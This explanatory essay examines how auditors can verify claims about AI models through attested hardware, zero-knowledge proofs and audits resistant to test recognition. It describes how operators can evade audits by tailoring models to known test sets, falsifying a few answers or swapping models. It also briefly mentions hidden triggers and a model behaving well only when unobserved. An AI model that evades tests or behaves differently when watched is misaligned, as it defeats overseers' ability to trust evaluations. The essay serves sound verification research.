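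A tamper-evident enclosure is a case that shows damage, or erases the keys inside, when someone opens it. It suits equipment that can stay shut for years, but AI servers need repairs, and every repair without a witness breaks the chain of evidence. Building the protection into the chip would be better. The essay describes a project to do this, in which the signing chip alone is a four-year programme. The chips would not store a key but regenerate it from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy.

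Inspectors can confirm where a machine is and who controls it. Proof of Cloud, a project by companies that depend on attestation, sends human witnesses to do this. They have to verify one processor at a time, which does not scale, according to the essay. Random sampling reduces the work if the operator has tampered with many of its servers. The inspector still has to recognise the tampering, and an operator that copied a key before the inspection may have left no evidence.

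Revoking a key means that the maker or the verifier stops accepting it. Under Intel's new standard, resetting a processor gives it a new identity, and any statement of ownership for the old one becomes invalid. This deals with a stolen key but not with the weakness that exposed it, which the essay says lasts as long as the hardware, so an operator that took one key could presumably take the next. Resetting a processor therefore makes most sense when the processor moves from the operator to a custodian.

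To avoid relying on the operator's chip, the verifier could buy a machine, keep control of it and run the same approved program on the same inputs. A simpler device could record traffic on the operator's network. According to the essay, having several independent parties run the same work makes a false result harder to sustain, because one honest party can reveal a mismatch, but it also makes secrets less safe, because any party can leak them. Schnabl and colleagues make the same point about running an audit on several makes of chip. The operator would have to let its model run on hardware it does not control, which developers have resisted.

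For a commercial claim like A, a neutral cloud company with freshly reset processors is probably the best of these options now. States that distrust each other's companies have more reason to pay for a device of their own.

### Safety tests inside attested hardware

Attestation can also let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The auditor wants to hide its questions so that the developer cannot train on them, and the developer wants to hide its model. Both can send their material to an enclave, where a program they have both approved runs the model on the questions.

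Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on an H100. The auditors' questions came from a private safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Each side checked the enclave's report, then sent its material over an encrypted connection. The enclave released only overall scores and then shut down. Some of the code was also secret, so the design lets each side hide parts of it. Software restricts the hidden parts to calling approved functions, none of which can send data out.

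This test went considerably further than a 2024 trial in which GPT-2, an old, small model, answered five rows of a dataset. The parties to this test were cooperating, and the machines were in Google's own cloud, so an auditor who suspected Google of tampering with its hardware would have had no independent custodian to rely on. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 article.

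The earlier prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was far more expensive because it ran on CPUs. They put a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, into an Amazon enclave and asked it 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 for a GPU without an enclave. Their prices come to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar CPU without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about twice as much as the plain CPU and 48 times as much as the GPU. (The figure of 21.7 times that they give for the enclave matches the plain CPU instead.)

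Limited memory forced them to compress the model, which then answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. Their system can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but no signature can establish that a test of the compressed model is good evidence about the original.

Newer GPUs have removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. On a well-configured system, confidential mode reduced throughput for a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Badly configured systems lost 30% to 40% of their throughput.

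Asad and Grunseid traced much of that loss to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A simulated step of text generation with 181 separate commands took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when they bundled the commands. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its speed because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data, so a 100-day training run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. They measured performance on one machine, including energy and memory use, and assumed that confidential mode was secure. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the enclave.

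Chantasantitam and colleagues extend attestation to training, which matters for rules about what data a developer may use. Training data is often too large for the enclave's memory, so the program reads it in random order from an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter it at any time. Their program hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes into a total that doesn't depend on their order. The verifier can compare this total with the one for the declared dataset. On an Intel processor with an H100, they report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They aimed to add little overhead to confidential computing on the same machine, so the 11% is probably in addition to the overhead of confidential mode.

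With these designs, an auditor can verify that the operator tested a particular file and ran the test as described. They are less useful for verifying that the operator reported all the results. In the system of Trask and colleagues, for example, the party that launches the enclave can also switch it off. An auditor should therefore keep its own count of the tests that started and ask about any that never finished.

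### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Attestation also assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

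*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as confirming that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. NIST (2026) also called for a faster transition. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

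Intel and AMD currently sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve signatures, a widely used family of methods that post-quantum standards are due to replace. Nobody has named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether these signatures are among them. If they are, a practical way to forge them could let an attacker compromise every chip that uses the method, from anywhere. That could be worse than a stolen key, which compromises only one chip and requires access to it.

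The announcement is a reason to ask a chip's maker which signature method it uses and when it will replace it, but not a reason to stop using attestation reports, since it does not show that anyone can forge them today. *Cryptographic agility* (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises organisations to keep pace with cryptography, which is now changing faster than usual. That is harder for chips that stay in service for years than for a website. A verifier can protect the reports it already has by giving their hashes to an independent party now. Someone who learns to forge the signatures in 2028 could not then add a false report to the list of hashes from 2026, provided the hash function is still secure.

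Post-quantum signatures would not stop an operator with physical access to a chip from extracting the new signing key, if it is able to, and forging reports that pass verification.

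## Prove a property of a model that stays secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince a verifier that a statement about a secret model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The proof doesn't depend on any secret in the operator's hardware, so a stolen chip key doesn't help anyone forge one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof system for AI services that doesn't require trusting the company running the model or any chip maker. The verifier needs to trust only the mathematics, the software that checks the proof, and the choice of what to prove, which has caused much of the trouble so far.

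### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Every such proof has a public statement and a secret witness, the information that makes the statement true. A standard teaching example uses two balls, one red and one green, and a verifier who cannot see colour. The public statement is that the balls have different colours, and the witness is which one is red. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who sees two colours can always tell, but if the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

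The example has the three properties that cryptographers require of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness, as for any other check, limits how often a false statement passes. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The example has the last property because the verifier already knew whether a swap took place and could have written out the whole exchange without the prover. The formal definition likewise requires that a program without the witness can produce exchanges that nobody can distinguish from real ones.

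Certifying a model requires knowledge soundness, a stronger form of soundness under which the prover must possess a valid witness. A useful proof shows that the operator holds a model that passes the test, and that the verifier already has a commitment to that same model. Proving only that some model passes is not worthwhile, because that is nearly always true.

To prove that a language model produced an answer, the operator typically rewrites the model's calculation in whole numbers and commits to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the intermediate results. The operator then answers random challenges that a false record would almost certainly fail. The random column in Alpay and Başaran's check on matrix multiplication is a simple example. Many systems calculate the challenges by hashing what the operator has already sent, so anyone can check the finished proof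 later.

### A certification from start to finish

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model decides correctly, and the insurer wants to keep it from competitors. A certification might go as follows:

1. The auditor gives the insurer an audit set, such as 1,000 past claims with the correct decision for each.
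2. The insurer sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
3. The insurer proves that the committed model decides at least 95% of the audit set correctly. The public statement contains the commitment, the audit set and the threshold. The witness is the model and the salt.
4. The auditor signs the commitment, and the insurer puts the model into use.
5. Each customer receives a decision along with a proof that the model behind the signed commitment produced it.

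The calculation inside the proof in step 3 is simple. If h(x) is the model's decision on claim x and y is the correct one, then

error rate = (number of claims for which h(x) differs from y) ÷ (number of claims in the audit set)

and the model passes if this is at most 5%. Step 5 deals with the swapped model in Claim A, since another model would not match the commitment.

### When the operator sees the audit set first

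The proof in step 3 covers those 1,000 claims, but customers care about the claims they will make next year. Luck and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy can differ between audited cases and new ones. They acted as a dishonest operator that knows the audit set before it commits, and chose training data that would make the model do well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. One model got over 99% of the audit set right but less than 30% of fresh cases from the same population, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no decision. The cryptography still worked as designed, because the statement it proved about the audit set was true.

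Most of the experiments used public datasets on subjects such as employment and credit, and decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. The audit sets had 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smallest dataset, and the researchers held out 30% of the data to measure real performance. In an experiment representing the insurer, the model denied nearly every new claim, though its denial rate in the audit stayed close to an honest model's. In another, the model treated men and women alike during the audit, then almost as differently as possible afterwards.

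The effect was weaker on neural networks, which averaged 89% in the audit and 70% on fresh cases over ten runs on the employment data. Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They did not test large language models, so the gap between 99% and 30% is not an estimate of what an AI developer could achieve. For any model, however, the proof covers only the audit set and guarantees nothing about other cases.

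A proof that the insurer trained its model correctly would not have helped, because the training was correct and the fault was in the data. An auditor might therefore want a proof that the training data resembles the audit data, and researchers have built zero-knowledge versions of such statistical tests. Luck and colleagues prove that forged data can always pass one common test, which compares averages, and that a broad family of similar measures has the same weakness. In their experiments, the forged datasets all passed the tests and scored as closer to the audit data than honest data did.

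They then reviewed nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly exposed. Three of the six rely on data that the operator chooses. The other three don't specify when the operator learns the audit set, but suggest that auditors could use public datasets, which an operator can study in advance.

The schemes that held up use different methods. In one by Kang and colleagues, the operator commits before the customer reveals the test cases, and both sides put down a deposit, which the operator loses if it is dishonest. FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues, certifies the model's fairness separately for each customer's case. OATH, by Franzese and colleagues, keeps checking fairness on the questions customers actually ask. Even these schemes prove results only for the cases they check, and they don't calculate what those results imply for other cases.

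### Commit first, then draw new cases

Luck and colleagues propose to fix the problem by changing the order of the steps. The operator first commits to its model, the auditor then draws the audit set at random, and the operator proves how the committed model performs on it. The auditor must choose the cases independently of the model and its training data. It can't use any case the operator has already seen, which rules out public benchmarks and audit sets from earlier rounds.

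This works because the model is fixed before the operator knows the test cases, so the operator can't tailor it to them. A model with a high error rate will probably make many errors on a large random sample of new cases. This is true however the operator built the model, so the auditor doesn't have to detect forged training data.

Their definition of a secure certification likewise concerns the population the audit set came from, rather than the audit set itself. With high probability, a model that has the property across the population should pass, and an operator whose committed model clearly lacks it should fail. The operator can't change the model after committing to it, and the auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the result.

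The word "clearly" is needed because the error rate in a sample can differ from the model's true error rate. Suppose the rule allows 5% errors and the auditor accepts a margin of 2 percentage points, passing any model with at most 7% errors in the sample. A model with a true error rate of 5% will nearly always pass, and one with a rate above 9% will nearly always fail. A model in between may pass or fail, so the certificate supports only the claim that the error rate is at most 9%.

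Luck and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a model beyond that limit is at most the chance of a misleading sample plus the chance that someone fools the proof system. The chance of fooling the proof system is usually tiny. Song's system, for example, is designed to keep it below one in a trillion in its strictest setting. Nearly all the risk is therefore that the sample misleads, which depends on its size.

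### How many new cases an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often a sample misleads. If the auditor draws n independent cases, the chance that the error rate in the sample is below the true rate by a margin d or more is at most

e^(-2nd²)

where e is about 2.718. For 95% confidence this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2d²)

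With a margin of 2 percentage points, d is 0.02 and n is 2.996 ÷ 0.0008, or about 3,745 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number:

| Margin | New cases for 95% one-sided confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 600 |
| 2 percentage points | 3,745 |
| 1 percentage point | 14,979 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 59,915 |

Luck and colleagues use stricter figures. They calculate that 10,000 cases with a 2-point margin, or 40,000 with a 1-point margin, keep the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a model below one in 1,000 each.

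A 2-point margin is too wide for Claim A, which says that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, because the auditor could then certify only that the rate is at most 5%. Hoeffding's formula requires 59,915 cases to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. But the formula covers every possible rate, and rare events vary less from sample to sample, so a calculation specific to these two rates requires only about 1,600 cases.

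An auditor would need only 299 if it failed the model at the first harmful answer, as in the earlier calculation for false log entries. But a model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, well within the rule, would then have a 78% chance of failing.

The auditor needs a new set of test cases for every audit, because the operator usually sees the cases while proving the result. With a 2-point margin, each audit takes 3,745 cases, so four audits a year take 14,980. Repeat attempts increase the number further, because an operator that adjusts a bad model and tries again gets another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk of a lucky pass at 5% over ten attempts, the auditor can allow only 0.5% for each, which raises the sample per attempt from 3,745 to 6,623 cases.

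New cases can be expensive, particularly if experts have to write them or decide on the correct answers. Luck and colleagues suggest two alternatives to collecting them constantly. The auditor can keep the audit set hidden during the test with further cryptography, which lets both sides compute on data that neither reveals, or it can check the answers customers receive. An enclave like the one Trask and colleagues used can also hide the questions, but then the chip is part of the trusted base again.

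All of these figures depend on the audit cases coming from the same population as the customers' questions. If the audit cases look different, a committed model may treat them differently, and the proof will still be valid.

### Proving that an answer came from the committed model

Until recently, proofs of inference (running a trained model) were practical only for small models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and calls such methods impractical for production.

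A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a committed model generated a particular answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds.

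The table compares FlashProve with systems from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Sable* (2026) and Song, and with zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) remeasured. The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different statements, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
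| *Jolt Atlas* | 250,000 | 14 seconds | On a laptop |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | For one complete run |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 15 to 24 milliseconds per token | Does not yet hide the weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active) | About 9 milliseconds per token | Proves a whole-number version of the model |
| Song | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Checks random samples of the original calculation |

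At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove the answers to 3,745 test questions of 1,024 tokens each in about ten hours. Checking the proofs would take 18 hours, and they would fill 70 GB. A fresh safety test of a large secret model is therefore feasible.

Proving every answer to customers is impractical. Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 times the compute of ordinary serving, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. Proving a random sample takes far less compute. If the operator first commits to all its answers and the auditor then picks 299 at random, the auditor has a 95% chance of including a false one when another model wrote 1% of the answers. Proving 299 answers takes one GPU about 46 minutes. The operator has to keep the inputs, and a missing proof has to count against the operator.

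That last condition is hard on honest operators, because FlashProve proves a slightly different calculation from the one customers get. Commercial services use floating-point numbers, which they round at every step, while FlashProve uses whole numbers. Song points out that the results of the two versions diverge on long answers, and that they may produce different words when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest operator then can't prove the answer it gave, and a dishonest one could offer the same excuse. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty unless the operator serves the whole-number version to customers.

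Song's own design commits to a record of the floating-point calculation and checks random pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. In tests on five models, it rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks, mostly matrix multiplications. But with the default settings, an operator could get just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times the resources for the proof.

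The default suits a customer who suspects the provider of saving money with a cheaper model, since that would make almost the whole calculation wrong. It suits a safety regulator less well, because changing a few words can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes. The design commits the operator to both the model's weights and the hidden instructions the model receives. A certificate for Claim A should cover both, since different instructions can make the same model behave differently.

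Less computationally demanding methods give up part of the guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a proof that opens only a random path through the calculation. The verifier can check this proof in 12 milliseconds, but it reveals some of the weights. Recomputation can be even less demanding, but the verifier needs the model and its inputs.

Software errors also matter. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish its soundness and to build a slow reference verifier. The faster verifier for daily use gave the same results in every test. According to Pogorelec, the FlashProve team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Nobody has formally verified the software that produces the proofs. A bug there shouldn't make the verifier accept a false statement, because soundness has to hold whatever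 software the operator uses, but it could leak the model's secrets.

### What a proof of training leaves open

A proof of training shows that a committed model resulted from running a stated procedure on committed data. Such a proof could help check compliance with rules about how a developer may train. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a model's answer because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random. The survey also describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the operator proves the training once and can later answer an auditor's questions about the secret data, with a proof for each answer.

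Published proof systems are far too slow for a large training run. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that proves each update of a 10-million-parameter network in under a second, with 64 examples per update. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving 100,000 updates of a 10-billion-parameter model could take up to three years, and developers of large models use far more than 64 examples per update. The paper also notes that such a proof does not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

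*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports much better figures for proving a narrower statement, namely how well the committed weights score on the training objective for a public text. For models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 16 to 131 seconds, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. The operator doesn't have to prove each training step, so the verifier learns how well the model predicts the text but not how the operator trained it.

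Even a complete proof of training would not show where the data came from. The operator chooses the data, and the commitment establishes only that it used this data and no other, so the records could still be inaccurate, stolen or invented. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which describes a system for proving a model's answers one layer at a time, explicitly excludes both training and poisoned data from its scope.

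Luck and colleagues give an example from differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. One of the nine schemes proves that the operator added the noise correctly. But the amount of noise is right only if each person appears in the data once, which the scheme does not check. If some people appear more than once, the proof remains valid, but they get far less privacy than the certified level.

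New audit cases don't solve this problem, because the promise is about the training data itself. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the operator could prove that every record has a different signer. They leave for future work an efficient version and a proof that it resists other kinds of forged data. Someone independent would also have to establish that the signers are real people.

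For Claim B, a proof of training could show that a declared job matched its description in the log, but it provides no evidence about undeclared jobs.

### Properties that a proof cannot express

To prove that a model has a property, the operator needs a program that takes the model and some data and returns yes or no. Such a program can check accuracy against known answers or differences in outcome between groups, but it can't check whether answers are harmful, because people have to judge that. An auditor can instead have the operator prove only which answers the committed model gave, and the auditor's staff can then grade them. If another AI model does the grading inside the proof, the certificate shows only that this model rated the answers acceptable.

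Some properties are impossible to check in full, such as the claim that no prompt makes the model explain how to build a certain weapon. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token prompts. Testing a sample can put an upper bound on how often the model fails on ordinary questions, but if a hidden trigger appears in one question in a billion, an audit of 3,745 cases will almost certainly miss it.

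Other properties lack an agreed definition. Nobody has written a program that determines whether a model is honest or only behaves well while it has no opportunity to misbehave. Capabilities work has no precise definition either, so a proof for Claim B could show that the labels in the log were added up correctly, but not that the labels themselves are right.

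## Test a model when its operator can recognise the test

Even when no program can determine whether a model has a certain property, an auditor can question the model and judge its answers. But the questions pass through the operator, which may treat an auditor differently from a customer. Two cases from outside AI testing show what a company can do when it knows how a regulator will check it.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean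 Air Act Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice said an engineer admitted that he and others designed the software after realising they could not build a diesel engine that met the stricter American standards.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software, because the cars ran cleanly during it. Regulators began to investigate only after researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* (2017) lists obstruction of justice for destroying documents among the charges and gives the penalty as $2.8 billion.

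The other case concerns Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta knew Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams (the story is reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to internal documents, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's Japanese users searched for most, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The aim stated in the documents was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

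Meta denied that this was misleading, since it deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions presumably protected some users, but once Meta was cleaning up the results of particular searches, those searches no longer fairly represented the rest of the platform. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a fuller reprint of the story, adds that managers proposed removing keyword search from the library, but that the company kept it because it feared how regulators would react.

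Volkswagen's software detected tests from the car's behaviour, and Meta could predict the questions. The operator of an AI model may be able to do both, because it sees every question and the account that sent it. It often has advance warning too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current practice requires regulators to notify a company before auditing it.

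### How few answers an operator has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers an operator must falsify to pass a fairness audit. Suppose a model approves or refuses applications, and a rule limits the gap between the approval rates of two groups to 10 percentage points. The auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the true gap is 11 points. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the operator has to change only two answers. In general,

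answers to change ≥ (gap - tolerance) × (size of the smaller group)

If the smaller group had only 40 of the 400 applications, a single change would be enough.

The auditor can defend itself with canaries, which are test questions whose true answers it already knows from another source. It mixes them in with the rest, and a false answer to any of them exposes the operator. If the operator changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

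chance of detection = 1 - (1 - qm/n)^k

This is the formula for random checks of a log, with qm/n in place of the share of false entries. With five canaries, q = 0.8 and two changes in 400 answers, the chance of detection is about 2%. Fifty canaries would raise it only to 18%.

The formula assumes the auditor knows what the honest answer would have been. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting canaries from human labellers or from the operator's public service. Human labels are a poor guide if the model often makes mistakes. In one of their experiments the model was right only 67% of the time, so an honest operator would have contradicted about a third of correctly labelled canaries. A record of the service's answer to an ordinary customer is better, provided the operator cannot link the canary to that customer's earlier question.

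An auditor can also do much better than the formula by choosing canaries that the operator would want to change. Take the safety test in Claim A, and suppose that the model gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 questions when the limit is fewer than 10. The operator must replace at least 21 harmful answers with harmless ones. With q still at 0.8, five canaries chosen at random would catch it 8% of the time. Now suppose the auditor has already collected harmful answers to five of the 30 questions from the public service. The operator needs to change 70% of the harmful answers, so the chance that it changes at least one unrecognised canary is about 98%. (This assumes that the model gives the same kind of answer each time. Language models vary, so in practice the auditor would have to ask each question several times, before the audit and during it.)

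### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that stops the operator from concentrating its changes on the audit set. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a record from a database without revealing to the database's owner which record it was. The protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as 2,000 applications.
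2. The operator runs its model on all of them and gives the auditor a commitment to the answers.
3. The auditor picks 400 cases at random. For each one it sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one in the position it wants and zeros everywhere else.
4. The operator multiplies its table of answers by the encrypted list, without being able to read the list, and returns the result. When the auditor decrypts the result, it gets the one answer it asked for.
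5. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

The operator processes the whole table for every request, so it cannot tell which answer the auditor read. The auditor can check that the replies come from the committed table, and it learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit. A retrieval takes about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database, which is far larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers need, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte database.

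The operator now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 candidates. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample of 400 may show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues prove that an operator passes with probability at least 1 - δ if it makes this many changes:

(gap - tolerance + margin) × (size of the smaller group among the candidates)

where

margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ size of the smaller group in the audit set)

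For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05. With 200 people per group in the audit set, the margin is 0.209. With 1,000 people per group among the candidates, the total is about 220 changes. Five canaries would then detect the operator about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

The comparison may overstate the protocol's advantage, because the theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient to pass, and fewer may be enough. If approval rates are near 50% and the tolerance is 10 points, a normal approximation gives about 85 changes for the same 95% chance of passing, which lowers the chance of detection to about 16%. An operator willing to accept a 50% chance of passing needs only about ten changes. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the chance of detection falls back to 2%. The protocol therefore improves detection mainly when the operator wants a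 high chance of passing.

The theorem's target is also impossible to reach when the margin exceeds the tolerance. The operator must bring the gap among the candidates down to the tolerance minus the margin, and a gap cannot be smaller than zero. With 200 people per group, the margin is 0.21, so the tolerance would have to be at least 0.21, which is a very lax fairness rule. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,500 people per group.

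Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for models trained on three public datasets. They assumed that the operator wants to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing. The table gives the chance of detection with 50 canaries for five of their seven comparisons.

| What the model predicts, and the groups compared | True gap (points) | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
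|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit default, by gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit default, by marital status | 0.9 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The operator cannot reach the theorem's target in any of the seven comparisons, so the last column describes an operator that does the best it can by removing the whole gap. This is twice what it has to remove in the ordinary audit, so it changes twice the share of answers, which explains most of the improvement in detection.

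The protocol barely helps in the last row, where the gap is under one point and the smaller group makes up 8% of the candidates. The operator can erase that gap by changing 26 of 36,450 answers. Fairness rules are often meant to protect small minorities. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor sample each group separately so that the audit set includes enough people from the smaller group.

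The operator also knows that every candidate is part of an audit. It could treat all 2,000 applicants fairly and still treat its customers unfairly. Only the canaries connect the audit to the service that customers use. Godinot and colleagues discuss having the model answer encrypted questions, which would remove the need for a list of candidates, but this still takes a great deal of computation for large models. An attested test run hides the questions with much less computation if the auditor trusts the chip.

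### Private knowledge of the right answers

Canaries show the auditor how the operator's service answers. An auditor may also know how a competent model should answer, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study how much this knowledge helps. They call it the auditor's prior and define it as the set of models that the auditor would find believable for the task. The operator has to send answers that look both fair and believable.

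A prior is no use to the auditor if the operator knows it. Some set of answers must both match the prior and pass the fairness test, since otherwise the auditor could have declared the operator unfair without running an audit. An operator that knows the prior and the test can find those answers. The auditor therefore can't rely on public datasets or public models for its prior.

A private dataset with correct labels is more useful. The auditor compares the operator's answers with the labels and becomes suspicious if the error rate is too high, because falsified answers are often wrong. This method cannot work if the correct labels show no gap between the groups, because answers falsified to look fair would then match the labels well. The error limit is also hard to set. Suppose honest models for a task make errors in 10% to 15% of cases. An operator whose model is wrong 10% of the time can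 falsify another 5% of its answers and still look honest. If the groups are equal in size and all the changes fall in one of them, this hides a gap of 10 percentage points.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues got results of about that size in their experiments. They trained models to predict employment from US census records and to recognise features such as smiles in photographs of celebrities, then altered the models' answers with four standard methods for making a model fairer. The alterations could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, and in most cases could hide nearly all of a model's unfairness.

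They then set the limit at the error rate of the best model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The gap that an operator could hide shrank to zero for recognising smiles, an easy task on which different models reach similar accuracy, but some of it remained on the other tasks. A larger audit measures the operator's error rate more precisely, but it does not narrow the range of error rates that an honest operator might have.

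### Outside tests for a swapped model

For Claim A, the main worry is that customers get a different model from the one that passed the safety tests. Researchers have developed many tests for this kind of substitution that need no cooperation from the operator. Most target companies that resell access to a well-known model and may save money by substituting a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. On four models and two kinds of compression, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is did not help either, because models can usually give only their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction can make them give another name. The probabilities a model assigns to each word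 are stronger evidence, but four of the 11 services they surveyed did not provide them.

The best recent tests do much better when the auditor has its own copy of the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor uses its copy to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest services run the same model with different settings, which tends to make all the answers more likely or all of them less likely. The test corrects for this shared shift, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

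An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One substitute was an older release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform. When it wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected it 78% of the time with fixed settings and answers of at most 30 tokens, but only 7% of the time with longer answers and the default settings that a typical customer would use. This weakness is worrying for Claim A, where the most likely substitute is a closely related version of the tested model.

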